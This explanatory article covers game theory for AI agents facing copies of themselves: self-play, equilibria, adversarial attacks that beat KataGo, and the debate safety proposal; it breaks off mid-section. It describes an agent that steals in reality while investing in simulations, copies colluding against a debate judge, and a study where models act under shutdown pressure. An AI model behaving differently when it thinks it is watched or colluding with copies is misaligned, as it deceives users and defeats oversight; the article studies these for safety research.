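# Game-theoretic reasoning about advanced AI agents playing against copies of themselves

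## What does it mean for an AI agent to play against copies of itself?

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results also depend on what others choose. An AI agent, meaning a program that picks actions in pursuit of a goal, can be a player in a game just as a person can. Unlike a person, it can also play against a copy of itself, which is another instance with the same code or, in a neural network, the same weights (the numbers set by training). The copies may still receive different inputs, serve different people or have different roles in the game.

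The phrase "playing against itself" covers three quite different situations, and people draw a different kind of conclusion from each.

In one sense, it is a training method called self-play, in which developers improve an agent by having it play against current or earlier copies of itself. The agent always has an opponent close to its own strength, and it learns from both sides of every game. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go this way. Researchers who study self-play want to know how good the resulting strategy is and whether it would work against opponents that are not copies. The answers depend on the kind of game.

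Copies also meet after training, when many people use the same model at once. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long office market in which AI agents bought and sold real belongings for 69 of the company's employees without human intervention. In the run that counted, every agent was an instance of Claude Opus 4.5, and they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In one exchange between two Opus instances over an old folding bike, the seller's agent asked for $75, the buyer's offered $55, and they settled on $65. The two agents had the same weights but represented different clients. In this setting, the aim is to predict what a population of instances will do together, such as what prices they reach and whether they cooperate or collude.

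In the remaining situation, theorists run no program but imagine an agent that reasons perfectly, give it an opponent that reasons in exactly the same way, and ask what the agent ought to do. This agent derives from the player that game theory has traditionally studied. Bonanno (2015), in *Game Theory*, quotes the economist Robert Aumann's description of *Homo rationalis*, who "always acts both purposefully and logically" and has well-defined goals. Conclusions about such an agent are conditional. In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) claim only that certain things will be true of an AI agent if it behaves rationally, and do not predict that it will. They add that programs have already played rationally in Go and poker, which makes the assumption worth considering. An experiment can show that an existing system does not meet the condition, but not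 that the reasoning about the ideal agent was wrong.

These situations are easy to confuse. A program's success at Go after self-play is not evidence of how two deployed assistants will haggle, and a proof about ideal reasoners can't be applied to the program or the assistants until someone shows that they reason that way.

### The vocabulary of games

*A Primer on Strategic Games* (Apt, 2011) defines a game as a set of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff for each player at every combination of strategies. A strategy is a plan for playing the game. In the simplest games, a strategy is a single move. A payoff is a number that measures how much the player wants that outcome. The players choose at the same time, without seeing each other's choices.

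A strategy is a best response if no other strategy would earn the player more against what the opponents are doing. When every player's strategy is a best response to the others', the combination is a Nash equilibrium. In symbols, write *p*ᵢ for player *i*'s payoff, *s*ᵢ for its strategy and *s*₋ᵢ for everyone else's. The combination *s* is an equilibrium if

*p*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ, *s*₋ᵢ) ≥ *p*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ′, *s*₋ᵢ)

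for every player *i* and every alternative strategy *s*ᵢ′. No player gains by changing strategy alone. The definition leaves open whether two players could gain by changing together, and much of the interest of playing against copies lies in that gap.

Some games have no equilibrium in which each player makes a definite move. In Matching Pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One player wins a point from the other if the coins match and loses a point if they differ. Whatever they show, one of them would rather have shown the other side. A player can instead use a mixed strategy, choosing a move at random with set probabilities. If both players show heads half the time, neither can do better on average by changing strategy. The mathematician John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one equilibrium when players can use mixed strategies.

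Matching Pennies also shows that two copies of a program can get different results or make different choices. If the program always shows heads in either role, the copy that wins by matching wins every round. If each copy tosses its own coin to choose, the two will often show different sides.

In a zero-sum game, such as Matching Pennies, one player's gain is always the other's loss. In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Bargaining over a bike is mixed-motive because both sides would like a deal but disagree about the price. The economist Thomas Schelling introduced the term. *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020) quotes his explanation that "mixed" refers to "the ambivalence of his relation to the other player", not to a player's uncertainty about what it wants. According to *Open Problems in Cooperative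 AI* (2020), the great majority of simple two-player games leave room for cooperation, yet many of the best-known successes of multi-agent research came in games of pure conflict, which are unusual. These include backgammon, chess, Go, two-player poker and StarCraft.

A game is symmetric if swapping the players leaves the payoffs unchanged. Two copies playing it with the same information therefore face the same problem.

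### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The best-known symmetric mixed-motive game is the Prisoner's Dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), people usually credit its discovery to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who in early 1950 persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story of two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to confess. Each player either cooperates (in the story, stays silent) or defects (confesses). The payoffs below are the ones Apt uses, with the row player's first.

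| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Row defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Row gets more by defecting in both cases, so defection strictly dominates cooperation. The game is symmetric, so the same holds for Column. Both therefore defect and get 1 each, although they would each have got 2 if both had cooperated. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, and it is also the only one of the four outcomes for which another outcome would be better for both players.

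As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, each player needs to know only its own payoffs to follow this argument, and need not assume that the other is rational. Mixed strategies do not change the result. Against an opponent who cooperates with probability *q*, cooperation earns 2*q* on average and defection earns 3*q* + (1 − *q*) = 2*q* + 1, so defection is better by exactly 1 whatever *q* is. Compared with defecting, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2.

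However, the argument involves comparing Row's two moves while holding Column's move fixed. Some decision theorists deny that this is legitimate when Column is an exact copy of Row. The dispute over whether they are right is a long one, and it makes sense only once it is clear what the copies want.

### Copies need not be on the same side

Whether two copies of a program aim for the same outcome depends on the goal their shared code gives them. If the goal is that a certain forest should survive, both copies aim for the same state of the world. But two copies of a program whose goal is that it should itself score as many points as possible are rivals, because "itself" refers to a different instance in each case. Philosophers call such goals indexical. *How to Count AIs* (2026) observes that if an agent's goals are indexical, its copies count as separate agents, and their success or failure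 does not matter to the original.

Whether there is a dilemma at all depends on what the players care about. Bonanno illustrates this with a television show in which two contestants each choose to split or steal a prize of $100,000. Bonanno argues that a table of who gets how much money is not yet a game, because it leaves out the players' preferences. For a greedy contestant, stealing is never worse than splitting and sometimes better, while a fair-minded and benevolent contestant should split.

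The same treatment works for the table above. Read its numbers as points, and suppose that each copy cares only about the total that the two of them collect. The payoffs become these:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 4, 4 | 3, 3 |
| Row defects | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |

Now cooperation strictly dominates, and the argument for it doesn't depend on the players being copies. In intermediate cases, each copy values a point for the other at some fraction *w* of a point for itself. By cooperating, a copy gives up 1 point and gains the equivalent of 2*w* points, so it will cooperate whenever *w* is more than one half. In a true Prisoner's Dilemma, *w* is zero and the numbers in the table already reflect everything the player wants.

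Copies can serve their users badly even when their goals are nearly shared. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes a symmetric game, which two copies could play, in which two agents jointly provide a service. Each chooses a quality from 0 to 7, and the quality of the service is the lower of the two choices. Each agent values that quality, as the users do, but also gets a bonus of 4 for choosing the lower number, or 2 if they tie. At 7 and 7 each gets 9, but either could get 10 by dropping to 6. The same incentive applies at 6 and 6, and so on down. The only equilibrium is 0 and 0, where each agent gets 2 and the users get nothing. With a longer quality scale, the agents' goals can be arbitrarily close to the users' without changing this result.

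Cooperative behaviour alone does not show what existing models want. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) distinguish an agent that helps its copy out of concern for the group from one that helps because the copy happens to share its goals. The two behave alike until the copies' rewards conflict, when the first should keep helping and the second should stop. Perrault and Wilder placed several leading models in a simulated economy in which each instance has its own balance of credits, pays 10 credits of upkeep a round and shuts down permanently if the balance falls below zero. They found that different models cooperated for substantively different reasons. They also warn that changing how the task is framed can dramatically alter a model's behaviour, so these motives are not yet settled dispositions.

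An AI system may also have no fixed idea of what "itself" covers. It could identify with its weights, with the character it presents, or with a whole family of models. *The Artificial Self* reports that telling a model to adopt one of these identities can shift its behaviour as much as giving it a different goal. If so, a designer who writes "maximise your own score" has not specified whether two instances are rivals.

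### Why the case is practical for AI

Philosophers have long discussed duplicates and perfect predictors as thought experiments, though most people will never meet either. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that software is normally copied, and that different people may send copies of one agent to act for them. Conitzer (2019), in *Designing Preferences, Beliefs, and Identities for Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of two self-driving cars of the same make that pass each other on the road. Each serves its own owner and can drive aggressively or defensively, with payoffs like those of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each car knows that the other runs the same algorithm. If the manufacturer updates all its cars together with data from the whole fleet, it is not obvious whether the two cars are two agents or one.

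Engineers can also erase an agent's memory, which experimenters cannot ethically do to people. *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (2025) describes an agent that manages a user's money. It can invest the money, which is worth 1 to the agent, or steal it, which is worth 3. The user first runs the agent once in a simulation. If the agent steals there, the user never hands over the real money and the agent gets 0. The agent cannot tell the simulation from reality, so it must follow the same strategy in both. Always investing earns it 1 and always stealing earns it 0. If it invests with probability *p* each time, it earns 3*p* − 2*p*² on average. This peaks at 1.125 when *p* = 3/4, and the user then loses the money about 19 percent of the time. If the agent could tell the two apart, it would invest in the simulation, steal in reality and earn 3. One can equally well model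 the agent as a single forgetful player or as a team of two copies that do not know their roles.

The third practical difference is that one agent may be able to read another's program, or run it to see what it does, before choosing a move.

Conitzer and Oesterheld conclude that advanced AI needs new work at the foundations of game theory. They have in mind real losses like those in the "flash crash" of 2010, when the Dow Jones index fell by about 9 percent in a very short time and automated traders played a major role. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, makes a similar case on the grounds that machines can bind themselves to a promise or threat, modify themselves and model one another. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, leave open whether economists will need new concepts of equilibrium. They resist the idea that economists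 need only relabel the players in existing models, partly because nobody can be sure what a trained system is optimising. They do see its appeal, since developers build AI systems to optimise and economic models already describe optimising agents.

The older theory still applies when two people each submit a program to play for them and the programs can read each other. Conitzer and Oesterheld show that one can treat the people as the players and the programs as their strategies, then look for a Nash equilibrium. Designers can use this analysis to decide what to submit, but it doesn't explain how an agent should itself reason, or learn to act, when it finds that its opponent is a copy. Conitzer and Oesterheld think a new theory is needed for that.

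## When does training against itself lead an agent to an optimal strategy?

Self-play works best in two-player zero-sum games. "Optimal" has a precise meaning in these games, and several training methods provably reach the optimum if they run long enough without approximation errors. Real systems do make such errors, and researchers have measured the consequences most thoroughly in Go.

### Why an equilibrium strategy is safe

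In 1928 the mathematician John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem. Write *u*(*x*, *y*) for the first player's average payoff when it uses the mixed strategy *x* and its opponent uses *y*. The opponent's payoff is then −*u*(*x*, *y*). In every such game with finitely many strategies,

max over *x* of min over *y* of *u*(*x*, *y*) = min over *y* of max over *x* of *u*(*x*, *y*) = *v*.

In a two-player zero-sum game, committing to a move first can be a disadvantage. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who reveals a move in advance loses to the best reply. Von Neumann showed that this disadvantage disappears if players reveal only the probabilities with which they will choose each move. Player 1's expected payoff under optimal play is then the same whoever commits first, and this payoff, *v*, is called the value of the game.

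Suppose that *x*\* and *y*\* form a Nash equilibrium. Then *y*\* is a best response to *x*\*, and because the opponent gains exactly what the first player loses, it is also the reply that hurts *x*\* most. Every other opponent leaves *x*\* with at least *v*. A player who uses *x*\* therefore needs to know nothing about whom it will meet. If the game has several equilibria, they all have the same value, and a player can take its strategy from any of them. (In mixed-motive games this fails, and which equilibrium the players reach becomes a problem of its own.)

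In a symmetric zero-sum game the value is 0, so an equilibrium strategy never loses on average, but it may win less than it could. For example, playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability earns 0 on average, even against an opponent who always plays rock.

### Measuring distance from equilibrium

In a symmetric zero-sum game, an agent's score against its own copy doesn't show how good the agent is. If both copies play strategy *x*, one earns *u*(*x*, *x*) and the other earns −*u*(*x*, *x*). These payoffs are equal by symmetry, so both are zero. An agent that always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors ties every game with its copy. A Go program that resigns on its first move wins half its games against a copy if the two alternate who moves first.

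Researchers use exploitability instead. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, define it for a pair of strategies π = (π₁, π₂), where *J* is the first player's expected return:

expl(π) = ½ [ max over π₁′ of *J*(π₁′, π₂) − min over π₂′ of *J*(π₁, π₂′) ].

An agent's exploitability is the average amount a worst-case opponent would win against it by playing half the games in each seat. In rock-paper-scissors, it is 1 for "always rock", since paper wins every time, and 0 for the even mixture. An agent with zero exploitability is playing an equilibrium, and no opponent can do better than tie with it on average over both seats.

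Computing exploitability exactly requires finding the best possible opponent, which is feasible only in games of moderate size. In larger games, researchers train an opponent to beat the agent and measure how well it does. This gives a lower bound on exploitability, because a better opponent may exist.

### Chasing the latest copy, or answering the average

The simplest form of self-play trains each new copy to beat the previous one. In rock-paper-scissors, if the first copy plays rock, the second learns to play paper, the third scissors, and the fourth rock again. Each new copy beats its predecessor in every game, so a developer who watched only those matches would think the agent was steadily improving, even though the fourth copy is the same as the first.

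Fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, trains each new copy against the average of all earlier ones. The table shows how this method proceeds from the same starting point. When two replies are equally good, the new copy chooses the one that earlier copies have used less.

| Round | New copy plays | Rock, paper, scissors so far | Best reply to the average earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rock | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
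| 2 | paper | 1, 1, 0 | 1/2 |
| 3 | paper | 1, 2, 0 | 1/3 |
| 4 | scissors | 1, 2, 1 | 1/4 |
| 5 | scissors | 1, 2, 2 | 1/5 |
| 6 | scissors | 1, 2, 3 | 1/6 |
| 7 | rock | 2, 2, 3 | 1/7 |
| 8 | rock | 3, 2, 3 | 1/8 |
| 9 | rock | 4, 2, 3 | 1/9 |

The pattern continues with three papers, three scissors and three rocks. The counts never differ by more than two, so each move's share approaches one third and exploitability falls towards zero. The newest copy still keeps cycling through the three moves, so to play them in these proportions, an agent has to pick one of its past copies at random before each game and play as that copy would.

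The simple method also plays the three moves equally often in this game, but only by luck. Suppose a win with rock pays 2 instead of 1. The simple method still cycles through rock, paper and scissors, playing each a third of the time, but the equilibrium is now to play paper half the time and rock and scissors a quarter each. An opponent who always plays rock earns an average of 1/3 per game against the equal mix. Fictitious play still finds the equilibrium, as Julia Robinson proved in 1951 for all finite two-player zero-sum games.

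### Regret minimisation

In a second family of methods, each player tracks its regrets. The regret for a move is the total the player would have scored by always making that move, minus what it did score. For example, a player who plays rock against paper loses a point. Paper would have tied, so its regret is 1, and scissors would have won, so its regret is 2. Under regret matching, the player next chooses moves in proportion to their positive regrets, so it plays scissors two thirds of the time and paper one third.

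With this rule, regret per round shrinks towards zero whatever the opponent does. In a zero-sum game, that is enough for the players' average play to approach equilibrium. Suppose that after many rounds neither player's average regret exceeds ε, and that the first player has earned *m* per round. No strategy would have earned the first player more than *m* + ε against the second player's average play, and no strategy of the second player would have held the first player's average play to less than *m* − ε. The gap between these best-response payoffs is at most 2ε, and exploitability is half that gap, so it is at most ε.

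Poker has far too many complete strategies for a player to keep a regret for each one. Counterfactual regret minimisation, which Martin Zinkevich and colleagues introduced in 2007, instead keeps separate regrets at each information state, meaning everything a player knows when it has to act. It weights them so that reducing each one reduces the regret of the whole game. Programs that beat professional poker players used this method. However, the most successful poker programs also rely on techniques that need more computation as the amount of hidden information grows. A Texas hold'em player can have any of 1,326 hands, while in Stratego, a board wargame in which each side hides the identity of its 40 pieces, the pieces can be arranged in more than 10³³ ways.

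### AlphaZero's loop

In chess and Go nothing is hidden, so a player never needs to randomise and each position has a definite value under best play. AlphaZero was built for games of this kind. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, describe the training loop as the open-source Go program KataGo uses it:

1. A neural network looks at a position and gives two outputs, a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning.
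2. A tree search uses both outputs to look ahead, spending more effort on promising lines, and arrives at a better choice of move than the network made alone.
3. The program plays whole games against itself with moves chosen this way.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities imitate the search and its winning estimates match the results of the games.

The improved network then guides a stronger search, and the loop repeats. Each pass should improve the strategy in the positions that come up, but the loop doesn't test it in other positions.

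DeepMind also used self-play to study games. In 2020 its researchers worked with the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik on nine altered versions of chess, including one without castling and one in which players may capture their own pieces. They trained AlphaZero from scratch under each set of rules, had it play itself, and counted wins and draws to judge how balanced and how decisive each version would be. Human players would have needed years to gain comparable experience. But these results come from games between two copies of a strong program, and they match the results of perfect play only to the extent that the program plays perfectly.

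### Populations of agents

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, use a population of past agents as the opponent. The developer plays every pair of agents against each other, records the results in a payoff table, and computes the table's Nash equilibrium, which is a mixture of existing agents. A new agent then trains to beat the mixture and joins the population. When no new agent can do better against the mixture than the agents already in it, the mixture is an equilibrium of the full game.

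In rock-paper-scissors this takes three agents. The first plays rock, so the second plays paper. The equilibrium of the table with rock and paper is to play paper, so the third agent plays scissors. Once the table includes all three, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time, and no strategy beats that on average.

In a large game, the population may have to grow very big, and each new member requires a complete training run. That run only approximates the best reply, so the developer may stop too early because training missed a winning strategy. DeepMind's StarCraft II program AlphaStar used a related scheme, a league in which some agents trained only to expose weaknesses in the others.

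### Regularised policy gradients

Policy-gradient methods adjust a network directly after each batch of games, raising the probability of moves that turned out better than expected and lowering the probability of the others. When two copies train against each other this way in a game with hidden information, their strategies tend to cycle, drift apart or behave chaotically. For years researchers took this as a reason to prefer the methods above.

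The remedy is to add friction. In the version called magnetic mirror descent, the next strategy π is the one that maximises

E[*q*(*A*)] − α KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) KL(π, π*ₜ*).

The first term is the expected value of the chosen action *A*. KL measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The second term penalises distance from a fixed "magnet" strategy ρ, which may choose at random, and the third penalises moving far from the current strategy π*ₜ*. These two penalties damp the circling, so the latest copy settles down and developers don't need to average over old ones. The magnet also pulls the resting point away from the true equilibrium, so developers weaken it as training proceeds. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Fan and Farina, 2026) cites proofs that, in two-player zero-sum games, policy gradients with this kind of regularisation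 come within any chosen distance of equilibrium in a time polynomial in the number of states.

Rudolph and colleagues suspected that ordinary policy-gradient methods already contain enough friction and had looked weak because nobody had tuned them properly. They wrote programs to compute exact exploitability for five games with millions of information states each: a form of Liar's Dice, and four versions of tic-tac-toe and small-board Hex in which players cannot see each other's moves. They compared seven algorithms, testing 50 settings three times each for every algorithm and game, then rerunning the best five with ten new random seeds each, for a total of 7,000 training runs. The three generic policy-gradient methods reached the lowest exploitability overall. The algorithms representing fictitious play, PSRO and counterfactual regret minimisation did not outperform them, and the last two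 were mostly far behind.

Rudolph and colleagues do not call the question settled. Four of the five games resemble one another, they tested only one algorithm from each rival family although dozens of variants exist, and every run stopped at 10 million steps, when exploitability was probably still falling. The comparison is still better evidence than matches between programs, because it measures each strategy against the opponent that would do best against it.

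Fan and Farina have since improved on these methods. They noticed that in games with hidden information a good strategy remains random to the end, so the usual estimate of a move's value includes noise from the random moves that follow it. By averaging over those later moves, they cut exact exploitability by more than 15 percent compared with tuned baselines.

### Stratego and Generals.io

Simple self-play can now work well in large games with hidden information. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) presents one example, the Stratego program Ataraxos. The work appeared in *Nature* on September 30, 2026, according to *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego* (Zewe, 2026). One network arranges the pieces and another moves them. Both learn by self-play, with friction and update size starting high and decreasing during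 training. A third network learns to guess the opponent's hidden pieces. During a game, Ataraxos samples possible arrangements from these guesses, plays out candidate moves and makes one more damped update before choosing a move.

Sokota and colleagues tested their Stratego program, Ataraxos, in 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion and the most decorated player in the game's history. Ataraxos won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. Niemeijer knew the program would not adapt to him, had three weeks to look for weaknesses, and earned $100 for each win. At the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 games against attendees. The main training run lasted a week on 16 graphics processors, and the whole system cost a few thousand dollars to train. Google DeepMind (2022) announced an earlier Stratego program, DeepNash, which had reached the top three on the online platform Gravon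 but cost about 500 times as much to train.

The second system plays Generals.io, an online strategy game in which players expand across a grid, see only the cells next to their own, and try to capture the enemy's general. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) asked whether an agent needs to train against old opponents. Their agent trained only against its current copy, with no human games and no reward except for winning or losing. After training it for seven days on four GPUs, they entered it on the public one-on-one ladder for two months. It won 946 of 1,147 rated games and came first in all ten weekly standings. It won 189 games and lost 67 against the player the community regards as the best ever, and won 32 and lost 18 against the other top-rated human.

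Averaging still helped Straka and colleagues, who deployed a running average of the network's weights over roughly the last thousand updates instead of the final network. From the 4,000th update on, the averaged network was ahead of the latest one at every checkpoint, by a mean of 65 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 59 percent of games. They suggest that the average keeps some skill against opponents that the latest copy no longer meets. The idea is similar to fictitious play, but the proof for fictitious play doesn't cover it because averaging weights is not the same as averaging strategies.

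These records show that the agents are stronger than the people and programs they have played, but low exploitability would mean that no opponent, including a new one, could beat them by much. In Go, researchers set out to build a new opponent that could exploit a strong agent.

### Does superhuman play mean equilibrium play?

Wang and colleagues chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to beat. It was the strongest publicly available Go program, and robustness helps in Go because every opponent looks for mistakes.

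Wang and colleagues' attacker could only place stones or pass, like any player. During training, it could also query KataGo's network to see how KataGo would respond to a position, but it could not inspect the weights. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, so it learned to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. They first trained it against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it improved.

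The first attacker exploited the rules by leading KataGo to pass when ending the game meant losing on points. It won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used 0.13 percent as much compute as KataGo's. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing while the outcome was still open, and this attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

A second attacker, trained against the patched program, found a deeper weakness. It builds a small group of stones, lets KataGo surround the group with a ring of stones, and then surrounds the ring. KataGo has many chances to rescue the ring but does not take them. Its estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99 percent until just before the capture, often until one move before.

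KataGo's strength depends on how many positions it examines per move, which Go programmers count in "visits". With 4,096 visits it is far stronger than any human, and the attacker beat it in 97.3 percent of 1,000 games. With 10 million visits, which takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware, the attacker still won 72 percent of 50 games. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, the result at 4,096 visits means that KataGo's exploitability is at least about 0.95, out of a maximum of 1.

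The attacker is a poor Go player that loses to amateurs, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. This is a rock-paper-scissors loop at the highest level of play, although some researchers had argued that such loops fade as players of real games become more skilled. Many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, apparently without anyone exploiting this weakness.

Other programs had the same weakness. Without further training, Wang and colleagues' attacker won 6.1 percent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Those figures are low partly because the attacker plans its moves assuming that its opponent will respond as KataGo would. People were much better at adapting the method. A Go expert on the team learned it by studying the attacker's games, then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90 percent of games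 without computer help. He even won after giving the bot nine free stones, a lead that would make a human professional practically certain to beat anyone. Other players then used the method against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai.

### The defences

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of self-play games, at first 0.08 percent, from positions where the trap had already begun. This worked against the original attacker, which won none of 50 games against a May 2023 network that used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the new network, and the attacker began winning again.

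Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later KataGo networks and two more defences. One was a nine-round arms race, in which they alternated between training KataGo against the latest attacker and training the attacker against the improved KataGo. For the other, they built a new Go program with a vision transformer, a different kind of network, in case the old kind had caused the blind spot. The table shows the results of attackers trained against each defended program. The first row comes from Wang and colleagues and the rest from Tseng and colleagues.

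| Defended program | Attack | Program's visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | ring, retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | ring, retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | ring, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine-round arms race | ring, new attacker | 512 | 81% |
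| Vision transformer | ring, retrained | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, which was new, KataGo gives up two stones for no reason and then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. All the other attacks were variations on the ring, and a human would find them about equally easy to handle.

The defences had some effect. According to *Beyond the Board*, an account of the work by the research institute FAR.AI, the ring attack's win rate against the December 2023 network fell from 65 percent at 4,096 visits to 27 percent at 65,536. The new attacker that won 81 percent of games against the arms-race program at 512 visits won only 4 percent at 4,096. Fixed attacks are easy to defend against, but an attacker that can keep learning is harder to stop, and it often needed only a small fraction of the compute that had gone into the defended program. The newest network in these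 tests dates from May 2024, so they don't show how KataGo's later networks would do.

### Positions that self-play never visits

The most likely explanation is that the training data comes from games between copies, which evaluate positions in the same way. If both wrongly evaluate a large ring of stones as safe, neither tries to capture one, so neither loses a game because of the error and training doesn't correct it. An equilibrium strategy has to respond well in every position an opponent could bring about, but self-play explores only the tiny fraction of Go's roughly 10¹⁷² possible positions that two players who evaluate positions alike will reach.

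Tseng and colleagues propose this explanation by elimination, since the weakness appears in many programs and persisted after a change of network, but they did not test it by changing the self-play. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) suggests a similar explanation for an error by an AlphaZero-style network. The network rated a position at 0.99 for White, on a scale from −1 to 1, in a problem that Black can solve. The solution depends on a rare manoeuvre in which a player lets some stones be captured in order to capture in return, and such patterns may be too uncommon in the training data.

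Positions missing from training can't fully explain the failures, though. The defended networks had seen many rings in training and still failed when the ring was a little larger or had a different group of stones inside it. Amateurs quickly grasp the general idea, but the networks seem to have learned particular rings, so adding examples fixed one weakness and left similar ones.

Both teams name PSRO and the methods behind DeepNash as possible remedies, since these are meant to find such strategies during training and remove them. The evidence so far is mixed. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a two-player experiment in which agents from PSRO and from a league were harder to exploit than one trained alone, but a dedicated exploiter eventually won more than half its games against the agents from every method tested. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), exploiters earned about 1.0 unit per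 round against an early version of an agent for the bluffing game Liar's Poker, and still earned about 0.25 after the agent had much more self-play. Over the nine rounds of the Go arms race, finding new attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to resist them, which limited how many attacks Tseng and colleagues could train against.

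## Can a contest between two copies be designed so that honesty wins?

In Go, self-play pushes a program towards whatever wins under the rules. If a developer could design a game that agents win by telling the truth, self-play might likewise push them towards honesty, even on questions no human can answer unaided. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed such a game in *AI safety via debate* (2018). It is the best-known safety proposal that depends on predicting the equilibrium between two copies stronger than their judge.

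### The rules of debate

Two copies of an agent each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which copy gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and the agent is trained on the judge's verdicts. After training, users can skip the debate and use only the opening answer.

In debate, neither copy has to defend a falsehood, and both may give the same answer. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical question. If the claim holds, they hope that both copies will tell the truth in every Nash equilibrium and that self-play will find such an equilibrium and stay near it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) also makes convergence to such an equilibrium a condition for debate to work. The copies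 must also compete with each other and not collude against the judge.

Irving and colleagues compare debate to Go. A novice cannot tell whether AlphaZero's move is good, but can ask another copy of AlphaZero for the best reply, let the two copies play to the end, and count the score.

### One path through a large tree

Suppose the question is how many primes there are below one million. The answer is 78,498. The judge can add and can check whether a single number is prime, but doesn't have time to check a million numbers. Alice claims there are 78,499.

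1. Alice must say how many of the primes lie in each half of the range. The true figures are 41,538 and 36,960. Hers have to add up to 78,499, so at least one of them is wrong.
2. Bob points to a half with a wrong figure.
3. Alice splits that half in two and gives a figure for each part. Again at least one is wrong, and Bob points to it.
4. After about 20 splits a single number is left, and Alice's claim about whether it is prime is false. The judge checks it, and Bob wins.

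If Alice had given the correct total, she could have given correct figures at every later step, and Bob would have had no error to point to. Her best strategy is therefore to tell the truth at the start. The complete justification covers a million numbers, but the judge does only about 20 additions and checks one number.

Debates about everyday questions work similarly, with objections in place of splits. In another of Irving and colleagues' examples, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the user's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the express service takes only two weeks. The judge never hears about beaches or temperatures, because each copy makes only the point it expects to decide the debate.

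### What the complexity theorem assumes

To find out how far this could go in principle, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an algorithm *H* that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Working alone, *H* can answer the questions in the class P. If one agent supplies an answer with evidence, *H* can check the questions in NP. In a debate with one statement each, Alice can win on question *q* if

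there is an *x* such that, for every *y*, *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1,

where *x* is her statement and *y* is Bob's reply. Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the question, optimal play gives the right answer to every problem in PSPACE. These are the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time, and they include perfect play in Go with a limit on turns. The judge need not even read the whole debate. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, proved that inspecting a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length is enough.

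The theorem assumes that the judge applies a fixed rule without error, but people tend to accept arguments for what they already believe. It also assumes that both copies play optimally, however much computation that takes. Irving and colleagues came close to optimal play in a very small game, in which two players took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a judge that saw only those pixels. One player argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. The judge was right 59.4 percent of the time when it saw six random pixels and 88.9 percent when the players chose them. Optimal play may be out of reach in larger games, since it can require knowledge that a player lacks, as when Bob had to know which half of Alice's count of the primes was wrong in order to refute it.

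### Flaws that neither copy can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates between humans about physics problems. A dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong, but neither could find the mistake. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

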